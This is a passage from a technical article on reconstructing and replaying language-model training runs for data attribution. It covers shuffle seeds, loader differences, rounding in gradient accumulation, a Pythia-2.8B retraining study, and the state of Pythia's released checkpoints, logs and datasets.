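
Developers can instead publish the seed and the code that turns it into an order. OLMo-core's *olmo_core.data.data_loader* numbers the sequences, shuffles the numbers with a random generator, and saves the result. The generator's starting value is the run's seed plus the epoch number, counting from 1. A run with seed 42 therefore uses 43 in its first epoch and 44 in its second, so its second epoch has the same order as the first epoch of a run with seed 43 on the same data.

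In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the data order of OLMo 2 1B's last training phase from its seed. The phase covered 12,212,224 sequences over 23,852 steps. They then repeated it with 0.197% of the sequences replaced by chosen documents, and compared the result with the original model. Their audit confirmed that the new run followed the rebuilt order. The evidence that the original run also followed it seems to be mainly the published seed, code and data.

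A recipe like this can fail in several ways:

- **Different code.** MaxText, a Google training library, can read OLMo's data files. Its shuffling code imitates OLMo-core's, but MaxText combines the seed and epoch with a hash function instead of adding them. The same seed will therefore probably produce a different order.
- **A different file list.** Reordering the files changes which text each sequence number refers to. The OLMo-core list would look correct, because it depends on the seed, the epoch and the number of sequences but not on their contents.
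- **Different tokenized files.** One extra token at the start of a file moves every later sequence boundary in it. If the file then yields one more sequence, the total changes, and the shuffle produces an almost entirely different order.
- **Different hardware or batch size.** In MosaicML's streaming loader, the order can depend on the batch size per device and the number of machines at the start of the run. Levanter's *Data Loader Design* describes a loader that aims to produce the same batches on a cluster of any size.

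Re-tokenizing also makes it harder to test an attribution score by retraining without a document. *TokenSmith* (Khan, Godbole et al., 2025) points out that an earlier study that re-tokenized its corpus for each run could not control the order of the unchanged documents. The TokenSmith tool edits the tokenized files in place, which leaves everything else where it was.

Some loaders check for changed data with a fingerprint, a short code computed from a description of the dataset. OLMo-core stops with an error if the fingerprint differs from the one in the checkpoint, unless the developer overrides the check. MaxText computes its fingerprint from the sequence length, number format, tokenizer name, file paths and file lengths. This fingerprint would stay the same if a file's tokens changed but its length did not, so a release should also include checksums of the files' contents.

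The safest choice is to publish both the ordered list and the recipe for regenerating it. *SwaFlow* (Oba, Mizuki and colleagues, 2026) does this for a family of experimental language models. A formula calculates each position in the order from a seed, so training does not need a stored list, but the release includes one, along with a document index and code that checks the regenerated order against what the model trained on.

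Outsiders can also check a published data order statistically. Models tend to assign higher probability to text from later in training, so Kuditipudi and colleagues correlate the probability of each training sequence with its position in the order. The correlation is usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but it is detectable with enough sequences, and an unrelated order should give none. The test led them to suspect that one Pythia model had been trained on a different dataset from the one documented. It can expose a completely wrong order but would probably miss a few misplaced batches.

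### Looking up a step or a document

Pythia trained for 143,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences, each with 2,048 tokens. If batches and sequences are both numbered from 0, batch $b$ contains the sequences at positions $1{,}024\,b$ to $1{,}024\,b + 1{,}023$ in the training order. Batch 71,500 therefore contains positions 73,216,000 to 73,217,023.

The Hugging Face user pietrolesci has published the data for the deduplicated Pythia models in this order, as 143 files of 1,000 batches each. Batch 71,500, for example, is in *train-072000.parquet*, where people can query it without downloading the whole dataset. Each stored sequence has 2,049 tokens because the model reads 2,048 and is trained to predict the token after each one.

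Off-by-one errors are easy to make when matching checkpoints to batches. The checkpoint labeled 1000 has trained on batches 0 to 999, so a replay from it should begin with batch 1,000. In a training log with steps numbered from 1, the same batch would be 1,001.

If the data is still in its original order, the lookup takes one more stage. The entry at position 73,216,000 of the shuffle index gives a sequence number, and the sample index (or, in OLMo-core, multiplication) gives the location of that sequence's tokens.

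Going from a document to its steps reverses this. Suppose an OLMo-style loader cuts the data into 2,048-token sequences, and a document of 5,000 tokens starts at token 1,000,000,000 of a single large file:

1. Dividing the starting position by 2,048 gives 488,281.25. The document starts a quarter of the way through sequence 488,281 and ends in sequence 488,283.
2. The analyst finds these three numbers in the shuffled list. Say they are at positions 73,216,100, 9,400,000 and 140,000,000.
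3. Dividing these by 1,024 and rounding down gives batches 71,500, 9,179 and 136,718.

The model trained on the middle of this document first, on the beginning about 62,000 steps later, and on the last part near the end of the run. Leaving out the document would mean changing three updates.

Finding the document's starting position can take the most resources. TokenSmith can search tokenized data for a phrase and return its positions. Kuditipudi and colleagues built a 1.4 TB index from short token sequences to Pythia batches. The search should cover every copy of the text, since web corpora contain many duplicates. If the run lasted more than one epoch, the analyst must repeat the lookup for each shuffle. *OLMoE* (2024) describes a model that trained for 1.3 epochs, with a new shuffle at the start of each epoch and another before the last 100 billion tokens.

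### What an order file can miss

An order file normally describes the planned order, which the run may not have followed exactly. The file can also list more sequences than the run used. For example, the names of the Pythia index files give a count of 147,164,160 sequences, but 143,000 batches use only 146,432,000, so the last 0.5% were not used in training.

Restarts are a common reason that the actual data order differs from the planned one. After a crash, training resumes from the last saved checkpoint. If the data loader returns to the matching position, each batch contributes to the finished model once, even though the hardware processed some batches twice. If the loader starts again from the beginning, the model trains on early data a second time. A developer may also skip batches on purpose to get past a sudden rise in the loss. Researchers can establish the actual order only from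 a log of the batches used in each training step, excluding steps undone by a return to an earlier checkpoint.

A change in batch size can cause a smaller error. When OLMo-core resumes from a checkpoint, it takes the number of tokens already processed, divides it by the current batch size, and rounds down. If a developer stopped after 1,001 batches and doubled the batch size before restarting, the loader would resume after 500 of the larger batches, and training would repeat the last original batch. The code raises an error if the developer tries to make the same change during a run.

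Later phases of training often use a different mixture of data, and each mixture needs its own file list and order. OLMo-core has an option to ignore a changed fingerprint so that the mixture can change between phases. Megatron's loader for mixtures takes each sequence from whichever dataset is furthest below its target share, so changing one dataset's share can change the source of every later sequence.

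The training loss gives a rough check on such changes. The loss curves in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes another language model, visibly shift when the data mixture changes. They also dip 16 times in each phase, because each phase had 16 data files with duplicates at about the same place in every file. A rebuilt order that put those duplicates anywhere else would be wrong.

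A sequence can also be in a batch without contributing to the update. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that batches at sudden jumps in the loss often contained long runs of repeated text, but some of these sequences caused a jump in one data order and not after a reshuffle. The developers removed many such documents from the corpus and added a filter to the training code to exclude the rest from updates.

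The version in OLMo-core's source code for *olmo_core.data.composable.data_loader* detects any pattern of 1 to 13 tokens that repeats at least 32 times in a row. A sequence that contains one keeps its place in the batch but gets a mask, which sets its loss to zero, according to MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline*. The mask covers the whole sequence, so a long row of dashes in one document can cancel the contribution of an unrelated document in the same sequence.

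Banaei and colleagues report that filtering or displacing training data affected a few of the documents they inserted. If the filter masked a sequence, leaving that sequence out would have changed nothing, but an attribution method that ignored the mask would probably still give it a nonzero score. Anyone with the tokenized sequences and the filter settings can work out which sequences the filter masked, so a release only needs to include the settings. Developers can also mask individual tokens with separate files, which they would have to publish.

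### Questions that need the order

Trajectory-specific leave-one-out and any method that replays the run require the exact data order. Researchers also need it to answer questions about recency, such as whether a model repeats a claim because the claim appeared late in training. Banaei and colleagues could study how the effect of exposure fades because they knew when each inserted document appeared. For documents from the first 4,000 steps, only about 21% of the peak rise in probability remained at the end of the phase.

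A rough order is enough for the analysis by Nishida and colleagues, which requires knowing which two checkpoints each sequence fell between, but not the exact step. It is also enough for the segments in SOURCE.

Other analyses, such as searching the corpus for text that matches a model's output, don't need the data order. Influence functions and checkpoint TracIn also ignore the order, but their scores still depend on how the loader split the text into sequences.

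The order also seems to matter little for judging whether a document was in the training data. A common test compares the document's probability under the model with its probability under a reference model that never trained on it. Banaei and colleagues ran this test with two reference models, one with the same data order as the model and one with a different order. With the different order, the test kept 92% of the advantage over guessing that it had with the same order. This result measures how well the test separates documents on average, so the order may still matter for a single document's effect.

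Developers who cannot publish their data could still disclose part of the order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest releasing the relative order of a subset, such as the Wikipedia articles. That would be enough for their test of whether one model derives from another, but not for unrolling, which needs every later batch.

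## Seeds, software and exact replay

An analyst who has every batch in order still cannot be sure of repeating a run, because the training program also made random choices and the hardware rounded the sums it computed. A seed can reproduce the random choices, at least from the start of the run, but it does not affect the rounding.

### What a seed fixes

A computer's random generator follows a rule that turns one number into the next. For example, the rule "multiply by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16" always gives 6, 1, 8, 11 and so on when it starts from the seed 7. The latest number is the generator's state. If a run stops after two draws, it has to save the 1 to get 8 next. Restarting from the seed would give 6 instead.

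| Random choice | When the program makes it | What reproduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Once, before the first step | The seed and the initialization code, or the saved weights from step 0 |
| Shuffling | Before training, or at the start of each epoch | The seed and the shuffling code, or a list of the batches |
| Dropout (switching off random parts of the network) | At every step | The seed for a replay from the start; the saved generator state for a replay from a later step |

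Dropout is the hardest source of randomness to reproduce. Each graphics processor (GPU) usually has its own random number generator, so a full training state must include one generator state per GPU. A replay on fewer GPUs would switch off different parts of the network. Many large pretraining runs avoid this problem because they don't use dropout.

If a program takes all its random numbers from one generator, adding a layer to the model changes the shuffle that follows initialization, even under the same seed, because initialization uses up more numbers. JAX, a numerical library from Google, makes this easier to avoid because the code passes a key to each random function. An example in *Levanter* (Hall, Zhou and Liang, 2023) uses separate keys for the inputs, the targets and the weights.

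### Why equal seeds can give different weights

Rounding makes the result of a long addition depend on how the program groups the numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it stores as 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it stores as 1,010.

The gradient of a batch is a sum of this kind. In the original run of Pythia-2.8B, each of 64 GPUs handled 16 of the batch's 1,024 sequences, and the program combined the 64 results. Someone with 8 GPUs has to give each one 128 sequences. If only 8 sequences fit in memory at a time, each GPU processes 16 groups and adds up their gradients before the update, which is called gradient accumulation. The sequences and the formula stay the same, but the grouping changes.

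Other parts of the setup change the grouping or the rounding too:

- GPUs run each operation with a small program called a kernel, and different kernels may add in different orders.
- A new library version may choose another kernel for the same operation.
- Some GPUs can speed up 32-bit multiplication by rounding the inputs first, in a format called TF32.
- Some kernels add numbers in whatever order they arrive, so the result can vary even between two runs on the same machine.

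Deterministic kernels make a run repeatable on one setup, but a different setup can still produce different weights.

These differences start tiny, but training feeds them back into every later step. AdamW can also enlarge them at the start, because the size of its first update hardly depends on the gradient's size. If rounding flips the sign of a small gradient, the weight can move a full step in the opposite direction.

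### Reproducing Pythia-2.8B

*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, a blog post, measures several of these effects on a published model. Pythia models come in pairs, one for the standard version of the Pile, a large collection of English text, and one for a deduplicated version. Researchers tracing the origins of open models suspected that Pythia-2.8B-deduped did not train on the deduplicated text, apparently because of Kuditipudi and colleagues' order test. The post describes an attempt to check this by retraining the model.

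The reruns started from the published checkpoint for step 0, so the initial weights could not cause any difference and no saved optimizer state was needed. Some of the published 2.8B files were corrupt, so the author first had to find an intact copy.

The version of the training code tagged for Pythia led to two container files with different libraries, and someone at EleutherAI had to confirm which one the original run had used. That container had PyTorch 1.10.0, CUDA 11.1, version 0.3.15 of EleutherAI's fork of DeepSpeed, version 0.2.2 of the flash-attention library and a specific commit of the Apex library. A release could avoid this uncertainty by naming the exact container image for each run.

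The original run used 64 A100 GPUs. The author had at most 16 A40s or 8 A100s, and kept the batch at 1,024 sequences by accumulating gradients. The table gives the straight-line distance between the retrained and published weights for each candidate dataset.

| GPUs | Sequences per GPU at a time | Accumulation steps | Distance, standard Pile | Distance, deduplicated Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 A40 | 8 | 8 | 2.36 | 2.63 |
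| 8 A100 | 16 | 8 | 2.69 | 3.01 |
| 8 A40 | 8 | 16 | 2.72 | 3.00 |
| 8 A40, newer PyTorch and CUDA | 8 | 16 | 2.73 | 2.98 |
| 8 A40 | 4 | 32 | 3.75 | 3.93 |

All these distances are small. A distance of 2.36 over 2.8 billion weights is about 0.00004 per weight. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction, was above 0.99998 in every row.

Changing the GPU type, the attention code or the library versions hardly affected the rerun's distance from the published model. With the same accumulation setting, A100s and A40s both gave a distance of 3.00 on the deduplicated data. Two versions of the attention code both gave 3.01. These changes may still have affected the weights, since two reruns can be equally far from the published model and differ from each other.

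The author concludes that the number of accumulation steps mattered most, but the table only partly supports this. On 8 GPUs, going from 16 steps to 8 made almost no difference, while at 8 steps, 16 GPUs did better than 8. The number of GPUs may matter as much as accumulation. The author did not know why accumulation would matter and quotes the AI model Claude's explanation that different groupings produce different rounding. The arithmetic is right, but no experiment tests whether this accounts for the measured distances.

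### The 70M control

As a control, the author retrained Pythia-70M-deduped, whose dataset label nobody had questioned, for 1,000 steps.

| Step | Distance, deduplicated | Similarity, deduplicated | Distance, standard | Similarity, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.06 | 1.0000 | 0.06 | 1.0000 |
| 32 | 0.41 | 1.0000 | 0.44 | 1.0000 |
| 128 | 3.89 | 0.9999 | 5.06 | 0.9998 |
| 512 | 38.1 | 0.9897 | 42.3 | 0.9873 |
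| 1,000 | 113.3 | 0.9326 | 121.7 | 0.9222 |

Retraining on the deduplicated data, which was the right dataset, came closer to the published weights, as expected. But the similarity between the retrained and published weights still fell from 1.0 to 0.93 in the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps. That is an angle of about 21 degrees, compared with 23 degrees for the wrong dataset.

Another of the author's tests, which compares different shuffles of the deduplicated data at step 128, gives reason to doubt that rounding causes this drift. The last row shows the same result for the standard Pile.

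| Training data for the 70M model | Distance at step 128 |
|---|---|
| Deduplicated, EleutherAI's preshuffled copy, shuffled again by the training code | 3.89 |
| Deduplicated, the preshuffled copy as it stands | 3.93 |
| Deduplicated, not preshuffled, shuffled by the training code | 5.14 |
| Standard Pile | 5.06 |

The author confirmed from the first few tokens that the top two rows used different data orders. At most one can be the original order, yet their distances are almost equal. Perhaps neither order was right, in which case much of the drift came from training on the wrong batches. Or perhaps differences in rounding had already grown as large as the effect of the order. Running the same order twice on different numbers of GPUs and comparing the results would help separate these explanations. Until then, the fall to 0.93 shows how far a careful replay can drift, but not how much of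 the drift is due to arithmetic.

### What the reproduction says about the dataset

The 2.8B model matched the standard Pile more closely in every comparison of the two datasets, whereas the 70M control matched the deduplicated version more closely. The author also compared the suspect model with an earlier pair of 2.8B models that EleutherAI had trained separately. At all four steps checked, the suspect model was closer to the standard model in that pair than to the deduplicated one, with similarities of 0.456 and 0.418 at the end of training.

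The comparison with the earlier pair adds little, and the author calls it extremely noisy. At step 64,000, the two earlier models had a similarity of 0.367 despite their different datasets. The suspect model had a similarity of only 0.330 to the earlier standard model, which supposedly shared its dataset.

The author thinks the model probably trained on the standard Pile and that the evidence is "convincing but not conclusive", which seems about right. The control worked, and the order test by Kuditipudi and colleagues points to a problem with the same label using a quite different method. The main weakness is the effect of shuffling. In the 70M tests, the right text in one of the wrong orders was as far from the published weights as the wrong dataset was, so a 2.8B run on deduplicated text in an unexpected order remains possible. Retraining on the other shuffles of both datasets would help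 rule this out.

If the finding is correct, anyone who looks up the 2.8B model's batches in the deduplicated data will get the wrong sequences. A method that unrolls training would then score text that the model was not trained on at those steps. Nishida and colleagues analyzed six deduplicated Pythia models but not the 2.8B model, so this error would not affect their results.

Replay can therefore check a release's own labels as well as support attribution, and it does not have to cover the whole run. In the 70M control, replay with the wrong dataset ended farther from the released checkpoint than replay with the right one, by 7% at step 32, 30% at step 128, 11% at step 512 and 7% at step 1,000. Drift gradually hid the difference, so a longer rerun would have been a weaker test, and early checkpoints are especially useful. An analyst could also test a doubtful learning rate or weight decay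 by running each candidate value from the same saved state and seeing which ends closest to the next checkpoint.

### Training frameworks with identical reruns

A replay that matched every bit of the published weights would show that it used the right dataset, because a different one would have practically no chance of producing the same numbers. Some training frameworks are designed to make such replays possible. According to its documentation, Levanter, which Stanford researchers built on JAX, always gives the same results from the same configuration, even if the run stops and resumes.

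Hall and colleagues define the promise more narrowly, requiring the same code to run on the same hardware configuration, such as a v3-256, one size of cluster built from Google's TPU chips. As evidence, they plot the loss from four runs, including ones that stopped and resumed on different groups of chips, and the curves coincide. They report that the runs were bitwise identical, although a plot alone could not show that. The Pythia reruns had similarities above 0.99998 to the published weights without being identical, and their loss curves might well have looked the same on a plot.

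Levanter's largest public test is probably Marin-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Stanford that trained on more than 12 trillion tokens. Kilaru and Hall (2025) report in *Stanford's Marin foundation model* that the run stayed bit-for-bit reproducible through interruptions and moves between groups of chips and between hardware types. Partway through, it switched from two groups of 256 v5e chips to a single v4-2048 system.

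This goes further than the original definition, which covered only one hardware configuration. Kilaru and Hall do not compare the results of running the same steps on both types of chip, and the claim most likely means that each stretch of the run can be repeated on the hardware that originally ran it. If so, an outsider would need both types of hardware and a record of when the run changed from one to the other. The record would also have to include the changes the developers made to the learning rate, batch size and data mixture during the run.

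Identical reruns are still useful to a developer. Hall and colleagues mention sudden jumps in the loss, which can come from a bug, the data, the optimizer state or bad luck with random numbers. If the run repeats exactly, the developer can change one of these at a time. Exact repetition would also let the developer remove one document, rerun the remaining steps, and know that any difference came from removing it.

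An outsider with fewer chips would benefit less, because the program would group its additions differently. Levanter's data loader can supply the right batches on another cluster, but the sums can still round differently. Adding in one fixed order, whatever the number of chips, would avoid the problem but would probably slow down training.

### How closely a replay must match for attribution

Checkpoint TracIn and SOURCE compute gradients at saved weights, so they don't need a replay and rounding affects them only slightly. Methods that follow every training step, such as trajectory-specific leave-one-out and MAGIC, are more sensitive to rounding.

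The altered run has to be comparable with the unaltered one. A random error of 0.00001 in the test loss hardly matters if removing a document changes the loss by 0.001, but it hides the effect if the change is only 0.000001. An analyst can avoid most of this noise by doing both runs on the same machine with deterministic code, even if neither run matches the developer's original.

The replay also has to stay close enough to the original run, because if it drifts, its scores will be accurate for a slightly different model than the published one. In the extreme case, a replay with new seeds, Lee and colleagues found that rankings of training blocks no longer agreed. None of the experiments so far shows how well the rankings would agree at a similarity of 0.93.

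Deng and colleagues found that rounding error is relatively small, but their run had only 78 steps. They split the error of SGD-influence into a part due to the wrong optimizer, a part due to the linear estimate of the change in weights, and a remainder. The remainder, which contains all rounding and hardware effects and some smaller mathematical terms, was small at all three learning rates they tried.

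In the 16-step GPT-2 test of *dattri-LLM* by Liu and colleagues, the replay by Bergson's trainer matched the reference run's validation loss to within $10^{-5}$. MAGIC's scores from that replay predicted the results of retraining well, so the replay was close enough for a useful ranking.

To get such close agreement, Liu and colleagues used full 32-bit arithmetic with TF32 switched off, deterministic kernels, a plain version of the attention code, no dropout and a fixed seed. They could do this because they ran the original training themselves. A released model usually comes from a run that used faster, less precise arithmetic, and switching to 32 bits would make the replay diverge from that run.

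Some attribution software also requires a different trainer. Bergson's versions of MAGIC and SOURCE run their own training loops and cannot work inside OLMo-core's trainer. To use them on an OLMo run, someone would first have to reproduce the run's training steps in Bergson and check that the two programs produce matching results.

Researchers can test a replay by running the same window twice, with different numbers of GPUs or accumulation steps, and computing the attribution scores each time. If the rankings agree, rounding is not a serious problem over that window. If they differ, no single ranking from the window deserves much trust, even if the method does well on its own replay. They should also report the replay's distance from the next published checkpoint, so that readers can judge how closely it followed the original run.

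### Runs with different seeds

Exact replay reproduces a single run. To test whether an attribution result would hold in another, researchers need several runs that differ only in their random choices. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides these for the smaller Pythia models, with nine new runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, all trained on the standard Pile. With the original models, this makes 50 runs with 154 checkpoints each. The release includes the training logs and the files for rebuilding each data order.

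A new seed changes the initial weights, the batches and the sequences. The sequences change because the training code shuffles the documents before joining them and cutting the combined text into pieces. A 2,048-token sequence from one run therefore usually has no exact counterpart in a run with another seed. Anyone comparing scores across seeds has to add up the scores for each document first, or compare larger groups such as subjects or sources.

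At 160 million weights, van der Wal and colleagues also released six runs that change only one of the two factors.

| 160M runs compared with the original | Initial weights | Batches | Likely source of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three "weight-seed" runs | Different | Same | Initial weights |
| Three "data-seed" runs | Same | Different | Contents and order of the batches |
| Nine ordinary runs | Different | Different | Either |

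The weight-seed runs are the most convenient for testing scores of individual sequences because all three use the same batches as the original. Rounding could contribute to the differences in every row, but the collection has no repeat run with both seeds unchanged, which would have shown how much it contributes.

Nishida and colleagues used these runs to test their finding that literature moves a model toward its final weights early in training, while science and computing do so later. The pattern was very consistent when only the initial weights changed, and varied somewhat more when the data order changed. It also held in the ordinary runs they examined of models with 160 and 410 million weights, except seed 3 at the larger size.

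Van der Wal and colleagues had already identified that run as an outlier, along with seed 4 at the same size. Both runs had sudden jumps in the loss and finished with unusually low benchmark scores. Their weight statistics diverged from those of the other runs long before the scores fell. A researcher who had only seed 3 could easily have mistaken its oddities for a general fact about training data.

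Individual answers vary more between runs than overall accuracy does. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the models' answers to multiple-choice questions with those of the original run, using a measure that is 1 for identical answers and 0 for chance-level agreement. Agreement settled at about 0.5 after roughly 10,000 steps, even though the runs of each size reached similar overall accuracy.

Someone investigating why a model gives a particular wrong answer can begin by testing the other nine models of that size on the same question. If all ten give the wrong answer, the cause probably lies in the corpus or the architecture, and averaging scores over several runs makes sense. If only one does, the cause must involve that run's own batches, starting weights or arithmetic, and only that run's records can help identify it. At 160 million weights, the weight-seed and data-seed runs can narrow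 down the cause further. Larger Pythia models have no comparable set of runs, so a result from one of them may be specific to its seed.

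## What Pythia released

EleutherAI built Pythia for research on how language models change during training. The main suite has models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and EleutherAI trained each size once on the standard Pile and once on the deduplicated version. It later added models with 14 and 31 million parameters. The table lists the records for the main suite and draws mostly on a March 2025 copy of the project's README from Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

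| Record | What EleutherAI published |
|---|---|
| Weights checkpoints | 154 per model: step 0, the ten powers of two from 1 to 512, and every 1,000th step from 1,000 to 143,000 |
| Optimizer states | All 154 steps for the standard 1B model, and an uncertain selection for the others |
| Learning-rate schedule and optimizer settings | A configuration file for each model, plus training logs |
| Seed | 1234, the default in the GPT-NeoX training library |
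| Data order | Tokenized text, copies already shuffled for training, and a script, `batch_viewer.py`, that extracts any range of batches |
| Software | Version 1.0 of GPT-NeoX, with instructions for building a container |

According to EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* model card, the learning rate in every current run decays to a tenth of its peak. The peak ranges from 0.001 for the smallest models to 0.00012 for the two largest sizes. The logs should show whether each run followed its plan, but they are hard to use. EleutherAI calls the collection "messy", and its key to the logs covers only seven models, none at the two largest sizes. Some logs also have outdated names, such as "800M Pythia" for the 1B model.

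EleutherAI trained the models in fp16, a 16-bit number format, except for the 1B model. That model suffered a sudden rise in loss that EleutherAI could not fix in fp16, so EleutherAI used bf16, which covers a wider range of values. Programs that train in fp16 normally multiply the loss by a scale factor to keep small gradients from rounding to zero, so replaying an fp16 run requires the scale factor as part of the starting state. These programs also skip the update if the scaled gradients become too large, so a batch can be in the data order without having changed the weights.

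### Downloading the data in 2026

The original text of the Pile is hard to obtain. EleutherAI's *pile* repository contains a loading script but not the text, and Oumi (2025) warns that the script does not work with version 4 or later of Hugging Face's datasets library. NVIDIA's documentation describes the Pile as "no longer available". EleutherAI's model cards still direct readers to the official website or a community mirror.

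Attribution can use the tokenized files instead, since the published tokenizer can turn them back into text. These files are probably still downloadable in 2026, but the evidence is indirect. A file listing from early 2025 shows a full set for the standard models, and *pile preshuffled seeds* directs users to shuffled copies of both versions. A 2026 model card, *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, describes a new training run that streamed the deduplicated Pile.

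In the early 2025 listing, EleutherAI's *pile-standard-pythia-preshuffled* has 20 data files of 30 GB and one of 78.3 MB, or 600.0783 GB in total. A full run uses 143,000 batches of 1,024 sequences, each stored as 2,049 tokens. At two bytes per token, that also comes to 600.0783 GB, so the files are the right size to hold every batch and nothing else.

A matching size does not show that the sequences are in the right order, and the 70M retraining experiment did not settle this for the deduplicated data. pietrolesci's release includes the index files that turn the unshuffled deduplicated tokens into training batches. An analyst could use these to rebuild the order and compare it with EleutherAI's shuffled copy. EleutherAI publishes a checksum for the unshuffled file, so the analyst can at least confirm the input.

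The tokenized files do not record where each document came from. The original Pile labels every text with one of 22 sources, such as PubMed Central or GitHub. Without these labels, anyone comparing the influence of different sources has to classify the text again.

The index files for the PolyPythias seeds appear to need the unshuffled standard Pile, although their card says to combine them with the shuffled data. Each document index takes up 842 MB, enough for about 210 million four-byte entries, but the shuffled data is one continuous stream without document boundaries, according to *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*. The README links to unshuffled tokens only for the deduplicated version. The three weight-seed runs avoid this problem because they used the same batches as the original 160M model.

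### Which models have optimizer states

EleutherAI's documents are inconsistent about optimizer states. In the README, EleutherAI offers them for the final step of the deduplicated models and asks anyone who needs other steps to send an email. It explains that the files are large and that it expected little demand. At 14 bytes per weight, full training states for all 16 models in the main suite at all 154 steps would take about 106 TB.

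EleutherAI's repository card, *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints*, describes a much fuller release. The repository has 154 branches, one per checkpoint, each with the weights, optimizer states and training configuration. By the same 14-byte rule, the whole set would take about 2.2 TB. The card describes the files in this specific repository, so it is better evidence for the 1B model than the README's general statement.

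Pythia Paths, an independent set of notes on the suite, reports that many of the other native GPT-NeoX repositories now also contain optimizer states, though their naming and coverage are inconsistent. The states sampled for the notes also included the scheduler position and the random number generator's state.

| Model | Steps with optimizer states | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, standard | All 154 | EleutherAI's repository card |
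| 70M, standard | Step 1,000, possibly others | Pythia Paths |
| Deduplicated models | Final step, with others on request as of March 2025 | README copied by Ecosyste.ms |
| 2.8B, standard | None that an analyst could trust | Corrupt native checkpoints |
| Other standard models | Unclear | No complete list |

An optimizer state from the final step is the least useful kind for trajectory-based attribution, because no training follows it for an analyst to replay. It can still improve TrackStar, which uses the final averages to scale gradients.

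The 1B states also need checking before use. The names of the README's native repositories end in `v1`, except the 1B repository's. For the 2.8B models, the native repositories without that ending contain weights from an older run. An analyst should therefore convert a few 1B checkpoints and compare them with the ordinary 1B downloads for the same steps.

The optimizer states are in the format of DeepSpeed, the library that split them across GPUs during training. The 1B model card names a script that converts a checkpoint to Hugging Face format, and the converted files that EleutherAI provides contain only weights. Anyone who wants the optimizer averages in that format would probably have to match them to the weights on their own.

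### Corrupt and missing checkpoints

The 2.8B model has the most serious defects. The retraining post compares five generations of repositories, each with a standard and a deduplicated version.

| Repository name | Standard version | Deduplicated version |
|---|---|---|
| `pythia-2.7b` | No noticeable fault | No noticeable fault |
| `pythia-2.8b-v0` | Identical to `pythia-2.7b` | Identical to `pythia-2.7b-deduped` |
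| `neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b` | Every checkpoint is a copy of the older run's final weights | Same fault |
| `neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b-v1` | Every checkpoint is the same, and very close to the deduplicated model's final weights | Intact |
| `pythia-2.8b` | Single-file weights have the fault above; weights split over several files match the deduplicated model at each step | Intact |

Repeated checkpoints are easy to spot, because subtracting one from another gives zero. The split files are more likely to mislead, since their weights change from step to step as they would in a real run. An analyst would notice the fault only by comparing these files with the deduplicated model.

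The labels may also be wrong. The retraining results suggest that the model labeled as deduplicated trained on the standard Pile. If so, the split files could be the standard run, correctly named, and the missing run would be the deduplicated one. The post does not test this explanation.

EleutherAI was repairing the files when the post appeared. Until someone confirms the repair, the `v0` versions are safer for comparing standard and deduplicated training at this size, though they lack the checkpoints from before step 1,000, which EleutherAI added when it retrained the suite.

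Other files were missing. In *Step 51000 for pythia-12b missing*, the user yumpus reported that the 12B model had no weight file for step 51,000. A follow-up comment listed nine more missing 12B files, a missing 1B file at step 116,000, and nine models without a separate branch for step 143,000. EleutherAI uploaded the 12B files, promised the 1B file and closed the thread without mentioning the branches. The missing branches matter less because the main branch of each repository should hold the same final weights. The native 1B repository does list a checkpoint for step 116,000.

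EleutherAI's model cards describe the main branch and the step 143,000 checkpoint as identical, but Pythia Paths found that, for the deduplicated 70M model, they matched in only one of two file formats. A later conversion could explain the difference. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by recording the exact repository version and a checksum of the file they used.

### Wrong labels and inconsistent settings

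According to Pythia Paths, the repositories named `pythia-14m` and `pythia-31m` held models trained on the deduplicated Pile until late February 2026, although the README listed them as standard. EleutherAI has since moved those models to repositories ending in `-deduped` and put standard models in their place. The PolyPythias collection from van der Wal and colleagues now lists both moved models under their new names. EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped* card confirms that the moved 14M model was trained on the deduplicated Pile, but its description of the model as having no standard counterpart is out of date.

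PolyPythias treats the original models as seed 0 and compares them with seeds 1 to 9, which trained on the standard Pile. Pythia Paths traced the archived seed 0 results at 14M and 31M to models trained on the deduplicated Pile. At those two sizes, a difference between seed 0 and the other seeds could come from the dataset instead of the seed. Rerunning old code may not reproduce the published results, because the same repository name now leads to a different model.

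The first version of the suite has misleading step labels. EleutherAI trained the `v0` models with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion weights for 71,500 steps, with batches twice the current size. It then doubled the step labels to match the other models in tokens processed, so the checkpoint labeled 1000 is from step 500.

The labels work for comparing models after equal amounts of text, but not for calculations that depend on the number of updates. With these labels, SOURCE would use twice the real number of steps in each segment and underestimate how much of an early example's effect remains after later training.

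In the first version, the learning rate for the 6.9B and 12B models also fell to zero instead of a tenth of its peak, so the last few batches hardly changed the weights. EleutherAI corrected the schedule when it retrained the suite, and found no difference in benchmark performance between the two versions. An analyst who combined the old schedule with the new checkpoints would give examples from late in training too little weight.

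The current 6.9B and 12B models may still have another inconsistency. Pythia Paths, citing a GitHub issue, reports that their configuration files omitted a setting for the initial weights, so these models were initialized differently from the smaller ones. The change list on EleutherAI's model cards does not mention this. The claim is worth checking against the configuration files, because Pythia Paths contains at least one error. It states that the public seed runs cannot separate the effects of initial weights and data order, but six PolyPythias runs do.

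A different initialization would not affect attribution within one model, since the step 0 checkpoint contains the actual starting weights, but it would complicate comparisons across model sizes. If early examples had more influence on the 12B model than on the 2.8B model, for instance, the cause might be the initialization rather than the size.

### What researchers can do with these records

Pythia's weights, learning rates and data order are enough to run checkpoint TracIn, SOURCE and the analysis by Nishida and colleagues. That analysis is the clearest published example of attribution using the records as released. For the 1B model, SOURCE could also use the optimizer states at every checkpoint.

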